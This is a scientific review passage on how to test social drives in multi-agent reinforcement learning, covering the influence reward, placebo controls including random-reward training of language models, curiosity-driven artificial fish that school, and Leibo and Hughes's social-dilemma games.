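These scores leave out the matched baselines, which appear only as learning curves. The rise from 485 to 1,073 in Harvest therefore combines the effect of seeing others' actions with the effect of the reward. The scores also vary so much between versions of the same drive that how it is implemented seems to matter about as much as whether the agent has it. Agents that used predictions did best in Clean Up but worst of the three influence versions in Harvest, where they scored 588, only about 100 more than plain A3C.

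Collective reward is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In Harvest, a group can score very well because one agent never learns to collect apples, which leaves fewer agents to deplete them. Jaques and colleagues dropped the runs where this happened. This is reasonable, but if the drive changes how often an agent fails to learn, comparing the remaining runs is no longer fair. As a check, they multiplied collective reward by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still scored higher.

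### Rewarding messages instead of actions

In another experiment, each agent could send a symbol at every step, and the others saw it at the next step. Each agent had separate policies for moving and for sending symbols. Jaques and colleagues gave the influence reward only to the message policy, and trained the movement policy on environment payoffs alone. In the baseline, both policies learned from environment payoffs alone.

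This design rules out some unfriendly ways of gaining influence, such as blocking a partner's path or threatening it with a fine, because the drive never rewards movement. Listeners can ignore messages, and since they learn only from environment payoffs, they have a reason to respond only if the messages help them get apples. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more for most of training. In Clean Up, the best setting gave the message policy no environment payoff, so the influence reward alone was enough to train it.

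Jaques and colleagues also found that the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more reward themselves. The correlation was 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest, across 100 sampled combinations of settings and seeds. They take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. It is weaker evidence than the ablation, because some settings may produce better learners that both collect more apples and make more use of messages.

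### The trapped partner

Jaques and colleagues tested the drive more directly in a small world where one agent sits in a closed box. The other agent can open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. Plain A3C agents opened the box in 0% of trajectories once they had finished learning. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps, and the influence reward jumped when they did.

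Because the apples never run out, the freed partner takes nothing away from the agent, which loses only the time it spends opening the box. The environment also gives the agent nothing in return for opening it. In the earlier worked example's terms, p is zero and c is small, so even a weak drive could change the outcome. The difference between 0% and 88% is good evidence that the drive caused the opening, although the comparison is with plain A3C and not with a matched baseline.

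This result is much weaker evidence that the agent opens the box to help, because locking a partner up also changes its behavior a great deal. To test for a drive to help, an experimenter could start with both agents free and give one a lever that shuts the other in. An agent with that drive should leave the lever alone, while an agent with the influence reward might pull it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes a drive that could serve as a comparison, which rewards an agent for increasing the control that someone chosen by the designer has over their own future. If the designer chooses the partner, the agent should be rewarded for opening the box but not for shutting the partner in.

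### Tuning, the rising weight and staying close

Experimenters choose a learning algorithm's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each learning step. Jaques and colleagues picked them by random search, ran each choice with five seeds, and reported the best choice for each kind of agent. This is fairer than tuning only the agent with the drive. They also say they kept the search fair for the settings that both kinds of agent share.

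The influence agents had extra settings to search, however, including the weight β and the number of influencers, and each extra setting is another opportunity for a lucky result. If no setting made any real difference, and the average over five seeds varied by chance with a standard deviation of 20 apples, the best of 10 settings would come out about 31 apples above the true average and the best of 50 about 45 above, so the condition with more settings would seem to win by 14 apples. The usual remedy is to rerun the winning settings on new seeds. Jaques and colleagues partly addressed the problem by averaging over the five best settings for each kind of agent, and the influence agents still did better.

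The search also left the baselines less closely matched than the table of versions suggests. In Clean Up, the best prediction-based influence agent gave its predictor a weight of 15.0 in training, while the auxiliary-task baseline used 1.3. Part of the difference between them could come from training the predictor harder, although the search could presumably have chosen a higher weight for the baseline too and didn't. For basic influence in Clean Up, the best setting also rewarded agents for *being* influenced, so removing the drive removes two rewards. An agent rewarded for responding to others may coordinate better even if no other agent is trying to influence it.

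The weight on the influence reward started low and rose over 20 million to 350 million steps, depending on the setting, so agents could learn something about collecting apples before the drive reached full strength. This makes the drive's effect harder to identify, because the same total influence reward might have had a different effect if agents had received it from the start. Agents also kept the drive to the end. Lowering the weight again would be an easy way to add a withdrawal test.

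In the prediction-based version, an agent earned influence reward only for partners it could see. Jaques and colleagues added this rule because the predictions were less accurate for partners out of view. They acknowledge that it might encourage agents to stay close together, but consider this reasonable because people also like company. The rule makes it unclear whether the agents did better because they influenced one another or because they stayed within sight. This doubt doesn't apply to the basic version's results, since that version has no such rule.

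### A thesis that found no clear effect

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested social drives in the same two games with PPO, the algorithm that Yoshida and Man used. The thesis combines curiosity with empowerment, a drive that rewards an agent for control over its future surroundings. Jaques and colleagues describe their influence reward as a social form of empowerment. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that the drives changed the outcome, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. Both findings come from runs with untuned hyperparameters.

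This doesn't refute the original result, because the two studies differ in both algorithm and tuning. The drive's weight is especially hard to guess. Among prediction-based agents, the best weight, β, was 0.62 in Clean Up and 2.5 in Harvest, so an untuned weight could easily be too small to matter or so large that it distracts the agent from apples. Harvest also has a floor effect. If agents with and without a drive both fail to learn the game, comparing them reveals little about the drive.

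PPO's failure in Harvest may not be surprising. *SocialJax* found that in all its games, PPO agents had to share some of their rewards to reach good outcomes, and that in the open version of Harvest, all agents had to receive a common reward. Its version of Harvest has different regrowth rates, though, so the comparison is loose.

The thesis doesn't confirm the original result either. It counts against the stronger claim that social drives of this kind help regardless of algorithm and settings. A good replication would tune PPO agents with and without the influence reward, with equal effort for each, then compare them on new seeds.

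More recent work has mostly built on the idea. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence-based rewards with curiosity to improve exploration, and includes a curiosity-only baseline. That baseline helps separate influence from a general drive to explore, but the experiment uses a different game, so it isn't a replication. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) cites the influence reward as one path to cooperation in Clean Up, and relies on the original experiment.

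### Random rewards that improved a language model

None of the baselines so far includes a placebo reward, and the untrained decoder in the food-sharing experiments wasn't one either. The influence agents may therefore have done better just because they received some extra reward.

Work on language models shows that a reward given at random can do more than add noise, even though it doesn't favor any action on average. This is a reason to include a placebo condition, in which the agent receives such a reward.

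Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Normally, a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They replaced this with other rules, including one that decides the reward by coin flip. The table shows how much each rule improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

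| Rule for giving the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matches an answer chosen for being wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| The response contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

The placebo produced 21.4 points of the 29.1-point gain, so at most a small part of the gain on this test seems to depend on rewarding correct answers. An experimenter who compared only the trained and untrained models would attribute all 29.1 points to correct rewards.

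The effect depended on the model and the test. With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage for the Qwen model. The other reward rules changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model often writes its reasoning as Python code, even though it can't run the code. It did so in about 65% of answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those two rates stayed the same, an increase from 65% to 90% would raise the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is about 8 of the 21.4 points, so something else must have improved as well.

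Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in June 2025, but their February 2026 revision attributes the effect to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. Under random rewards, this limit affects likely and unlikely text differently and can strengthen habits the model already has. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, reports in his Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that tests without clipping supported this explanation.

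Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain from random rewards in the Qwen model but not in a Llama model, and concluded that it largely came from adapting to the answer format and recalling memorized problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. But having seen the test may not fully explain the gain either. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose a theoretical account of how random rewards could help even on problems that were not in the training data. They also find that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this is not enough to improve its score. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question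 open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

The starting score was also sensitive to the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from a meaningless prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers of this kind, including this one, with official or standardized scores for the same models. They argue that a training method should at least beat careful prompting, which requires no training. The same applies to agents in grid worlds, where an experimenter can make a drive look effective by putting too little work into the baseline.

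### What a placebo for influence would look like

The language-model result may not carry over directly to Clean Up. The influence agents had no pretraining, so they started with few habits for a random reward to strengthen. But they had formed habits by the time the influence reward reached full weight, and a reward added then could affect them differently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model the same answers to learn from and the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. A placebo's effect can therefore depend on what the learner has already learned, so the placebo agents should follow the same schedule as the agents with the drive.

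One suitable placebo would replay the influence rewards recorded in another run. The rewards would have the same size, frequency and rising weight, but would be unrelated to the agent's own effect on others. If agents with replayed rewards did as well as the influence agents, influence would not explain the improvement. If they did no better than the visible-actions baseline, the improvement would depend on the reward being tied to the agent's behavior in some way.

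The replay wouldn't show which part of the behavior matters. For the prediction-based agents, an experimenter could give a fixed reward whenever a partner is in view, with the total matched to what the influence agents received. That would test whether staying close is enough. Another placebo could reward agents for their effect on an object that drifts around the grid and reacts to them, to test whether control over anything that moves works as well as influence over a partner.

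The placebo also has to enter the learning algorithm at the same point as the drive. Mohamed and colleagues note that in an algorithm like PPO or A3C, a social term can be added to the reward or only to the weight that each action gets in an update. Only the first option changes what is learned by the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward. The influence term is added to the reward, so a placebo that bypassed the critic would miss any effect the drive has by making future rewards harder or easier to predict.

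## Artificial fish that school without any social reward

An agent with no social drive may still seek company if company satisfies another drive, such as curiosity. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) raised simulated fish that were rewarded only for seeing things that were new or hard to predict. The fish learned to swim in groups, much as young zebrafish do.

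### A tank copied from a zebrafish study

The biologists Hinz and de Polavieja followed zebrafish through their first weeks of life. The fish began turning towards one another about 7 days after fertilization, and did so increasingly until about three weeks. McGraw and colleagues rebuilt this experiment in a game engine. For each version of the curiosity reward, 20 artificial fish grew up together in a white-walled tank. Each fish saw the tank through a forward-facing 64 × 64 pixel camera, and at every step it moved fast or slowly while turning left, turning right or going straight. It received no information about which pixels belonged to other fish.

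Every artificial fish had its own neural network, which started with random weights and learned by PPO for two million steps. McGraw and colleagues saved the networks at 20 points during training and compared them with 20 days of data from real fish. The tank had no food or predators, so the environment payoff was zero. All reward came from one of four curiosity measures.

| Curiosity reward | How the program computes it |
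|---|---|
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) | One network turns each image into a short list of features, and another predicts the next features from the current ones and the fish's action. The reward is the prediction error. |
| ICM with random features | The same, except that the network producing the features keeps its random starting weights. |
| Random network distillation (RND) | One network learns to copy the output of another, whose random weights never change. The reward is the copying error, which tends to be smaller for images like those the fish has already seen. |
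| Contrastive | A network learns to describe images close together in time as similar and images far apart in time as different. The reward is the difference between its descriptions of two successive images. |

### Why a curious fish follows other fish

Suppose a fish with an ICM reward faces a blank wall and turns left. Its prediction accounts for the turn, so after some training both the prediction error and the reward are close to zero. Another fish in view can make any of six moves (two speeds times three directions), and the watching fish doesn't know which it will choose, so some error remains however long the watcher trains. The watcher therefore gets more reward by keeping a neighbor in view, and it has to follow because the neighbor swims away.

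McGraw and colleagues expected this result because social partners are usually the least predictable things a newborn sees. The way the fish lined up fits this explanation. The artificial fish mostly swam one behind another, whereas zebrafish also swam side by side. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both kinds of fish positioned themselves to keep their companions in view, since a zebrafish has an eye on each side of its body and the artificial fish had a single camera in front. However, artificial fish with the same camera that were rewarded for company might line up the same way.

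### Measuring attraction

The distance between pairs of artificial fish fell over training, as it does in zebrafish. Two fish could be close together just because both prefer the same part of the tank, so McGraw and colleagues paired each fish's positions with its partner's positions at random moments in a different trial. This shuffling preserves any preference for a place but removes any response to the partner. With all four rewards, the actual pairs were significantly closer than the shuffled ones.

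The comparison is good evidence that the fish respond to each other, but it doesn't show why they do. It also provides little evidence of how reliably each reward produces grouping, because the 20 fish in a tank learned together, so the ten test pairs are not ten independent runs.

A second measure uses a simple rule that Hinz and de Polavieja fitted to their zebrafish. If a fish has N₁ neighbors on one side and N₂ on the other, its probability of turning to the side with N₁ is

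P = p_s · N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p_s) · ½

The attraction parameter, p_s, is the share of time a fish spends responding to others. When it responds, it turns towards a neighbor chosen at random, and the rest of the time it turns left or right with equal probability. In zebrafish, p_s rose from 0.01 at 6 days to 0.47 at 24 days and reached 0.54 in adults. An adult with a single neighbor on its left should therefore turn left with probability 0.54 + 0.46/2 = 0.77. Artificial fish trained with each of the four rewards ended training with a p_s at least as high as that of adult zebrafish.

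The rule gives the same 0.77 if there are three neighbors on the left and none on the right. Real zebrafish did turn equally often towards one fish and towards three, but the artificial fish turned more often towards three. McGraw and colleagues point out that a rule developed for sticklebacks, another fish, describes this pattern. Curiosity may also explain it, since a view of three moving fish should be harder to predict than a view of one. If so, the response to group size could help distinguish curiosity from some social drives. For example, a reward for being close to the nearest fish would not increase with group size.

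### Fish raised alone and fish with little curiosity

McGraw and colleagues also copied a study in which zebrafish grew up with companions of one of two pigment types and later preferred that type, whatever their own pigment. They raised four orange artificial fish in one tank and four blue ones in another, then stopped their learning and let each fish choose between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most spent almost all their time near the familiar color, compared with about 62% for the real zebrafish. Because the artificial fish always grew up with companions of their own color, this version doesn't separate a preference for familiar fish from a preference for similar ones. However, an artificial fish probably couldn't detect its own color, since it started with random weights and its camera faced forward.

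Fish raised alone showed little or no preference for companions. The preference was therefore not already present in the untrained network, and the curiosity reward produced it only when there were companions to learn about.

McGraw and colleagues also raised fish with the weight on curiosity cut from 1.0 to 0.001. These fish showed little or no preference for the familiar color in the choice test, and they spent equal time with both colors when all the fish swam together. This is close to a drive-ablated baseline, but curiosity was the only reward the fish had. Multiplying an agent's only reward by 0.001 doesn't change which policy is best, but it probably makes the reward too weak to learn from, and a fish that has learned almost nothing won't prefer one color to another. The result shows that the preference depends on learning from some reward, but it doesn't show whether that reward has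 to be curiosity. A placebo, such as curiosity rewards replayed from another fish at their original size, could help test this.

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), has a similar weakness. Lee, Wood and Wood trained groups of ten bird-like agents with a curiosity reward (ICM). They measured grouping with an index that is about 1 when agents are scattered at random and approaches 0 when they cluster. In a fenced field with grass and trees, agents raised together scored 0.40 and agents raised without groupmates scored 1.19. Grouping appeared when the curiosity weight was 0.1 or 1.0, but not when it was 0.01.

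These agents also lost 0.001 for each step forward and nothing for standing still. With a curiosity weight of 0.01, a forward step has to raise the prediction error by more than 0.1 to offset this penalty immediately. With a weight of 1.0, the increase only has to exceed 0.001. The least curious agents may therefore have stopped moving. Because they started each trial at random positions, motionless agents would score about 1 on the index, the same as agents that wandered and ignored one another. Recording how far the agents traveled would distinguish the two cases.

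### Why the fish prefer what is familiar

According to Lee and colleagues, a reward for unpredictability produces a preference for familiar companions only because learning stops before the test. During training, groupmates are the best source of prediction error, so the agent learns to approach things that look like them. It keeps this habit after learning stops, even though it no longer receives any reward. An agent that continued to learn would keep looking for unpredictable experiences and might well choose the unfamiliar color.

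McGraw and colleagues compare the end of learning to the sensitive periods of young animals, after which early attachments tend to last. Ending learning is a reasonable way to model imprinting, but it prevents the choice tests from showing whether curiosity would sustain the preference. If learning continued, a curious fish should lose interest in companions it had learned to predict, while a fish rewarded for company should stay with them.

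There is some evidence for this loss of interest. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) built an agent that stands in the middle of a room, chooses where to look, and is rewarded for improving its predictions. Early in training, the agent often looked mainly at lifelike moving figures, then turned away as its predictions became accurate. Fish in a tank might stay interested in each other for longer, since they are all learning and their behavior keeps changing.

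### Why a baseline without any drive is too weak

Suppose an experimenter gives the fish a company drive, which rewards them for every step spent near another fish, and the fish form groups. When the experimenter sets the drive's weight to zero, the fish get no reward, so they learn nothing and don't group. This ablation shows that the company drive caused the grouping in these fish, but not that grouping requires a social drive, because curious fish also form groups.

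A better design switches the company drive and curiosity on and off independently.

| | Curiosity off | Curiosity on |
|---|---|---|
| **Company drive off** | No reward to learn from | Fish group, as McGraw and colleagues found |
| **Company drive on** | Fish should group | Fish should group, perhaps no more than with curiosity alone |

The right-hand column has the comparison missing from the simple ablation. Fish with curiosity alone are the proper baseline for claiming that the company drive adds something. But curiosity alone already raises p_s to the adult value, so a company drive may have little room to increase it further. To see what the company drive does, the experimenter needs a situation in which the two drives favor different behavior.

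### An unpredictable object that is not an agent

One way to create such a situation is to put an object in the tank that is harder to predict than a fish but has no social qualities. Lee and colleagues did part of this when they tested imprinting. They raised each agent alone with an object that didn't respond to it. The object picked a movement at random, repeated it for ten steps and then picked again. Curiosity led the agents to become attached to this object, and they later spent more time near it than near one of a different color or shape.

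In that experiment the agents had no groupmates to choose instead. A stricter control would raise a fish with two moving objects of the same size, color and average speed: a fish shape that swims in a fixed circle and a ball that changes direction at random. A fish rewarded for prediction error should learn to follow the ball, and a fish rewarded for being near other fish should learn to follow the fish shape, provided the program counts it as a fish. The experimenter could then make the ball gradually more predictable to find out whether, and at what point, the fish rewarded for prediction error switches. Replacing the circling fish shape with a recording of a real partner would keep natural movement while removing any response to the learner.

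How a curious agent responds to the ball also depends on its kind of curiosity. Kim and colleagues tested several kinds in a room with three randomly moving spheres and one lifelike figure or pair of figures, which might chase, hide or imitate. They counted an agent as fixated on noise if it looked at the lifelike behavior much less than a randomly turning agent did.

*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) gave a virtual infant the same kinds of curiosity and no social reward. The infant shared a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver that started a game when the infant pointed at the caregiver or a ball. The table combines the two sets of results. "Disagreement" means a reward for situations where the predictions of several networks differ, and the two "progress" rewards compare the current network with older versions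 of itself.

| Reward | Settings with fixation on noise, out of 8 (Kim and colleagues) | Episodes in which the infant started a game (Doyle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 8 | 73% |
| Disagreement | 7 | 87% |
| RND | 4 | 91% |
| δ-progress | 0 | 42% |
| γ-progress | 0 | 14% |
| None, actions chosen at random | 0 | 39% |

An infant acting at random started a game in 39% of episodes, compared with 42% for one rewarded by δ-progress, so most of the latter's games probably had nothing to do with curiosity. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, γ-progress produced the most attention to lifelike figures, but in the infant it produced fewer games than random action. The rewards that did best with the caregiver were among those that let random movement distract the agent. A single version of curiosity is therefore a poor baseline. An experimenter should try several, tune each as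 carefully as the social drive, and compare the drive with whichever produces the most social behavior.

The fish rewards may differ in the same way. ICM learns features that help it identify the fish's own last action, and Kim and colleagues note that predicting learned features can partly protect an agent from fixating on noise. A fish with that reward might ignore the ball, while a fish with random features might chase it.

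Doyle and colleagues concluded that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity, without a social reward. The infants' behavior supports this for starting games, but some of the games involved little interest in the caregiver. Infants rewarded for prediction error mostly started the game in which the caregiver rolls a ball to them, and then spent most of their time knocking the ball back and forth between their own arms. The ball's motion remained hard to predict, so it kept producing reward. A useful control would be a machine that rolled out a ball whenever the infant pointed at it. If infants used the machine as often as the caregiver, that would be evidence that they started the game because of the ball.

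### General learning or specific instincts

McGraw and colleagues argue that evolution may not have needed to discover special mechanisms for social behavior, because a general learning system with a general drive would produce it in any animal that grows up among others. Their case is strong because the artificial fish learned from raw images, four different rewards all worked, and nobody fitted the fish to the zebrafish data. The same model also produced grouping and a preference for familiar companions, which researchers usually study separately. And a curious animal doesn't need inborn knowledge of what its own species looks like. They acknowledge that they have shown only that these mechanisms are sufficient, not that they are necessary.

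Byrnes holds that specific innate reactions are needed. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he argues that nearly all animals have inborn detectors for members of their own species, built from crude visual patterns, sounds, smells or touch. Learning then extends the reactions to other signs of the same thing, so a person can react to someone who isn't in the room. His best argument is that animals treat members of their own species differently, courting some, fighting others, and feeding their young. Curiosity gives an animal a reason to approach whatever is unpredictable, but doesn't explain why it courts one fish and attacks another.

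Research on zebrafish offers some support for inborn detectors. In *Perceptual mechanisms of social affiliation in zebrafish* (2020), zebrafish preferred pictures of a fish to a dot with the same area and color, and the preference was stronger when both moved. According to *Virtual social interaction reveals that the dorsal habenula-IPN pathway is essential* (2026), zebrafish in earlier work also seemed to prefer videos of natural fish movement to randomly moving dots, whereas a simple reward for prediction error would favor the dots. *Egr1 Is Necessary for Forebrain Dopaminergic Signaling during Social Behavior* (2022) describes a test in which a fish shape isn't necessary, because solitary fish follow a projected dot if it moves in short bursts like a fish of their own age. A detector for simple patterns of motion, of the kind Byrnes proposes, would respond to such a dot. *Visual recognition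 of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit* (2022) locates the recognition of this movement in a pathway that includes the optic tectum. The tectum is the fish counterpart of the brain area where Byrnes suspects such visual detectors sit in mammals.

If the zebrafish grew up with siblings, none of these observations shows whether they have an inborn detector. A zebrafish could learn the shape and rhythm of its siblings, then follow a dot that moves like them. McGraw and colleagues' artificial fish had no inborn detector, yet they also preferred what they had grown up with. Their learned preference for a pigment type doesn't count against Byrnes's view, because a gosling can have an innate drive to follow something and still learn what to follow.

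The two views make different predictions about fish that have never seen another fish. An experimenter could raise zebrafish alone from the egg, each with an unpredictable object that neither looks nor moves like a fish. At two to three weeks, when shoaling normally appears, each fish would choose between its object, a dot moving in fish-like bursts, and an equally new and unpredictable dot that moves differently. If zebrafish rely on general learning, they should prefer the object, as Lee and colleagues' agents did, and treat the two dots alike. If they have an inborn detector, they should prefer the fish-like dot to the other dot from the start. The second dot controls for curiosity, since a fish that is still curious might approach anything new.

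The general account also requires real fish to be curious. McGraw and colleagues cite evidence that intrinsic motivation drives learning in fish, but the University of Oxford's *Goldfish aren't curious* reports a study that found no curiosity in goldfish. It notes that other species might behave differently. If zebrafish also lack curiosity, it can't be the reason they shoal, even if it produces shoaling in the simulation.

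Later work suggests a position between the two. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) argues that agents with existing curiosity rewards of this family explore inconsistently and don't settle on a stable way of exploring, so they miss behavior seen in animals. It instead proposes rewarding an agent according to how far its current world model departs from a fixed model learned earlier in the animal's natural surroundings. Simulated zebrafish with this reward matched patterns in the behavior and whole-brain activity of real larvae. The experiments don't concern shoaling, and the drive is still general, but the fixed model gives the agent expectations about its surroundings from the start. If those expectations included other fish, an experimenter would need to check what the fixed model had learned about them before treating the agent as a curiosity-only baseline.

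## Selfish agents whose cooperation and aggression follow the environment's settings

The artificial fish had a social drive and no environment payoff. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied the reverse case, agents with no social drive that earned reward only from the environment. Whether these agents fought or worked together depended on a few settings of the game.

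### Gathering and Wolfpack

In both games, two learning agents acted in a grid world for episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to predict the long-run reward from each action. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning.

In Gathering, a player earns a reward of 1 for each apple, and apples grow back some time after they are taken. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits put the other player out of the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most when apples grew back slowly and removed players stayed out for a long time.

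In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. Some pairs learned to find each other and then hunt together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it. The wolf earns more by waiting, so the reward can explain why it does something that looks considerate.

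The table shows what happened as the researchers increased each setting.

| Setting increased | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Time an apple takes to grow back | More firing | – |
| Time a hit player stays out | More firing | – |
| Team reward relative to lone reward | – | More joint hunting |
| Capture radius | – | More joint hunting |
| Value placed on future rewards | More firing | Less joint hunting |
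| Network size | More firing | More joint hunting |

The result for the capture radius is weaker than the others. The researchers measured joint hunting by the number of wolves inside the radius at each capture, and a larger radius takes in more wolves even if they move as before. To separate this effect from a change in the wolves' behavior, an experimenter could take wolves trained with a small radius and measure their joint hunting with a large one.

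Network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games, which Leibo and colleagues explain by how hard each behavior is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but hitting the rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier than coordinating. Agents with small networks therefore gather peacefully and hunt alone. A larger network alone can make agents look more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, so it matters that a matched baseline has the same network.

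Selfish learning can also produce grouping. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), cooperators formed clusters because the agents had learned to move towards richer patches, though an observer might think they liked company. When the researchers removed the preference for richer patches from the learned policy, clustering fell to the level produced by random movement.

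### Turning learned policies into a payoff table

In a simple two-player dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets a payoff of R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. In their example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, so both reasons apply.

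Gathering has no single action for cooperating, so the researchers picked cooperators and defectors from the agents they had trained. They treated policies learned with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and those learned with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. For each combination of settings, they made a table of average rewards by matching randomly drawn policies against each other for an episode, recording the rewards, and repeating this until the averages settled.

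Most of the Gathering tables that met the conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts or games of Chicken (greed without fear), depending on the settings. Some settings in both games produced no dilemma.

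The payoff table shows which behaviors the environment rewards, but not how hard each one is to learn. Giving agents a larger network can change their behavior in opposite directions in two games with the same table.

### Guilt and envy depend on the game

Hughes and colleagues' work on inequity aversion shows a drive interacting with the environment. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which uses the same drive for comparison, gives agent i's reward as

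u_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ_j max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ_j max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's environment payoff, N is the number of players and the sums run over the other players. The weight α sets the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. Each e is a smoothed reward, which the program updates at every step by multiplying the old value by a number slightly below 1 and adding the new reward. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

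They tested each penalty separately in both games.

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, because agents clean the river | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement in sustainable harvesting, because agents fine overeaters |

A guilty agent in Clean Up can quickly reduce its lead over the others by cleaning, which grows apples for them. In Harvest it has to hold back from picking apples, and the right time to do so depends on a changing pattern of apples, so guilt is an unreliable signal of when to stop.

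Envy works in Harvest because fining immediately reduces the envious agent's penalty. Suppose the five smoothed rewards are 10, 6, 4, 0 and 0, and one of the agents at 0 has an envy weight of 5. Its penalty is 5 × (10 + 6 + 4)/4 = 25. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 and the leader loses 50. The envious agent's penalty then falls by 8.75, to 5 × (7 + 5 + 1)/4 = 16.25, which more than makes up for the 1 it lost. A selfish agent would also lose 1 but would get no immediate benefit. In Clean Up, a fine can discourage free riding but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

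Two small games confirm that a drive's effect depends on the available actions. In Take apples, the poorer agent can press a button that destroys the richer agent's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples. In Give apples, the richer agent can press a button that creates apples for the poorer one without reducing its own supply, and guilty agents pressed it. Selfish agents pressed neither button. Envy led agents to protect the apples in Harvest but to destroy them in Take apples, so an experimenter who tested envy in only one of these games could call it cooperative or spiteful, depending on the game.

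Guilt and envy also have different effects in the two-player game. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies both penalties to the payoff table. A defector who exploits a cooperator feels guilt and gets T − β(T − S), while the exploited cooperator feels envy and gets S − α(T − S). With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers above, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 − 4β. This is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.25, so a sufficiently guilty agent cooperates with a cooperator. Against a defector, the agent is never ahead, so guilt changes nothing and it still does better by defecting (1 instead of 0). This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that guilt works only when enough of the group has it. Envy makes being exploited worse, so it discourages cooperation unless there is some way to punish defectors.

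A guilt weight of 0.05 has more effect than a comparison with 0.25 suggests, because the smoothed rewards let a lead build up. If they keep 97% of their value at each step, a steady lead of 0.1 per step grows into a gap of about 3.3, and the penalty applies to the whole gap at every step.

### Schelling diagrams

A full payoff table becomes unwieldy with five or seven players, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. If the line for defecting is above the line for cooperating, this indicates fear on the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and greed on the right, where many do.

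For this test, the diagram should plot the environment's payoff without the drive. Where the line for cooperating is higher, a selfish agent already has a reason to cooperate, so cooperation there is not evidence for the drive.

To draw the diagram, an experimenter needs agents that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues forced this behavior. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) describes another method, in which a language model plays both roles. The instructions are identical except that cooperators are told to care about the whole group and defectors only about their own score.

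The diagram describes only the policies used to make it, but it can show that an apparent dilemma isn't one. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues used trained agents to draw diagrams for three games. The diagrams showed that Harvest and Clean Up were dilemmas but that Externality Mushrooms only looked like one, because selfish agents generally do better in the long run by choosing the more cooperative policies. A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it, and a green one gives 2, shared equally among all five players, so eating a green one immediately gives the eater 0.6 less than eating a red one. But each mushroom eaten makes more of the same color grow, and the eater later gets a share whenever someone else eats a green one.

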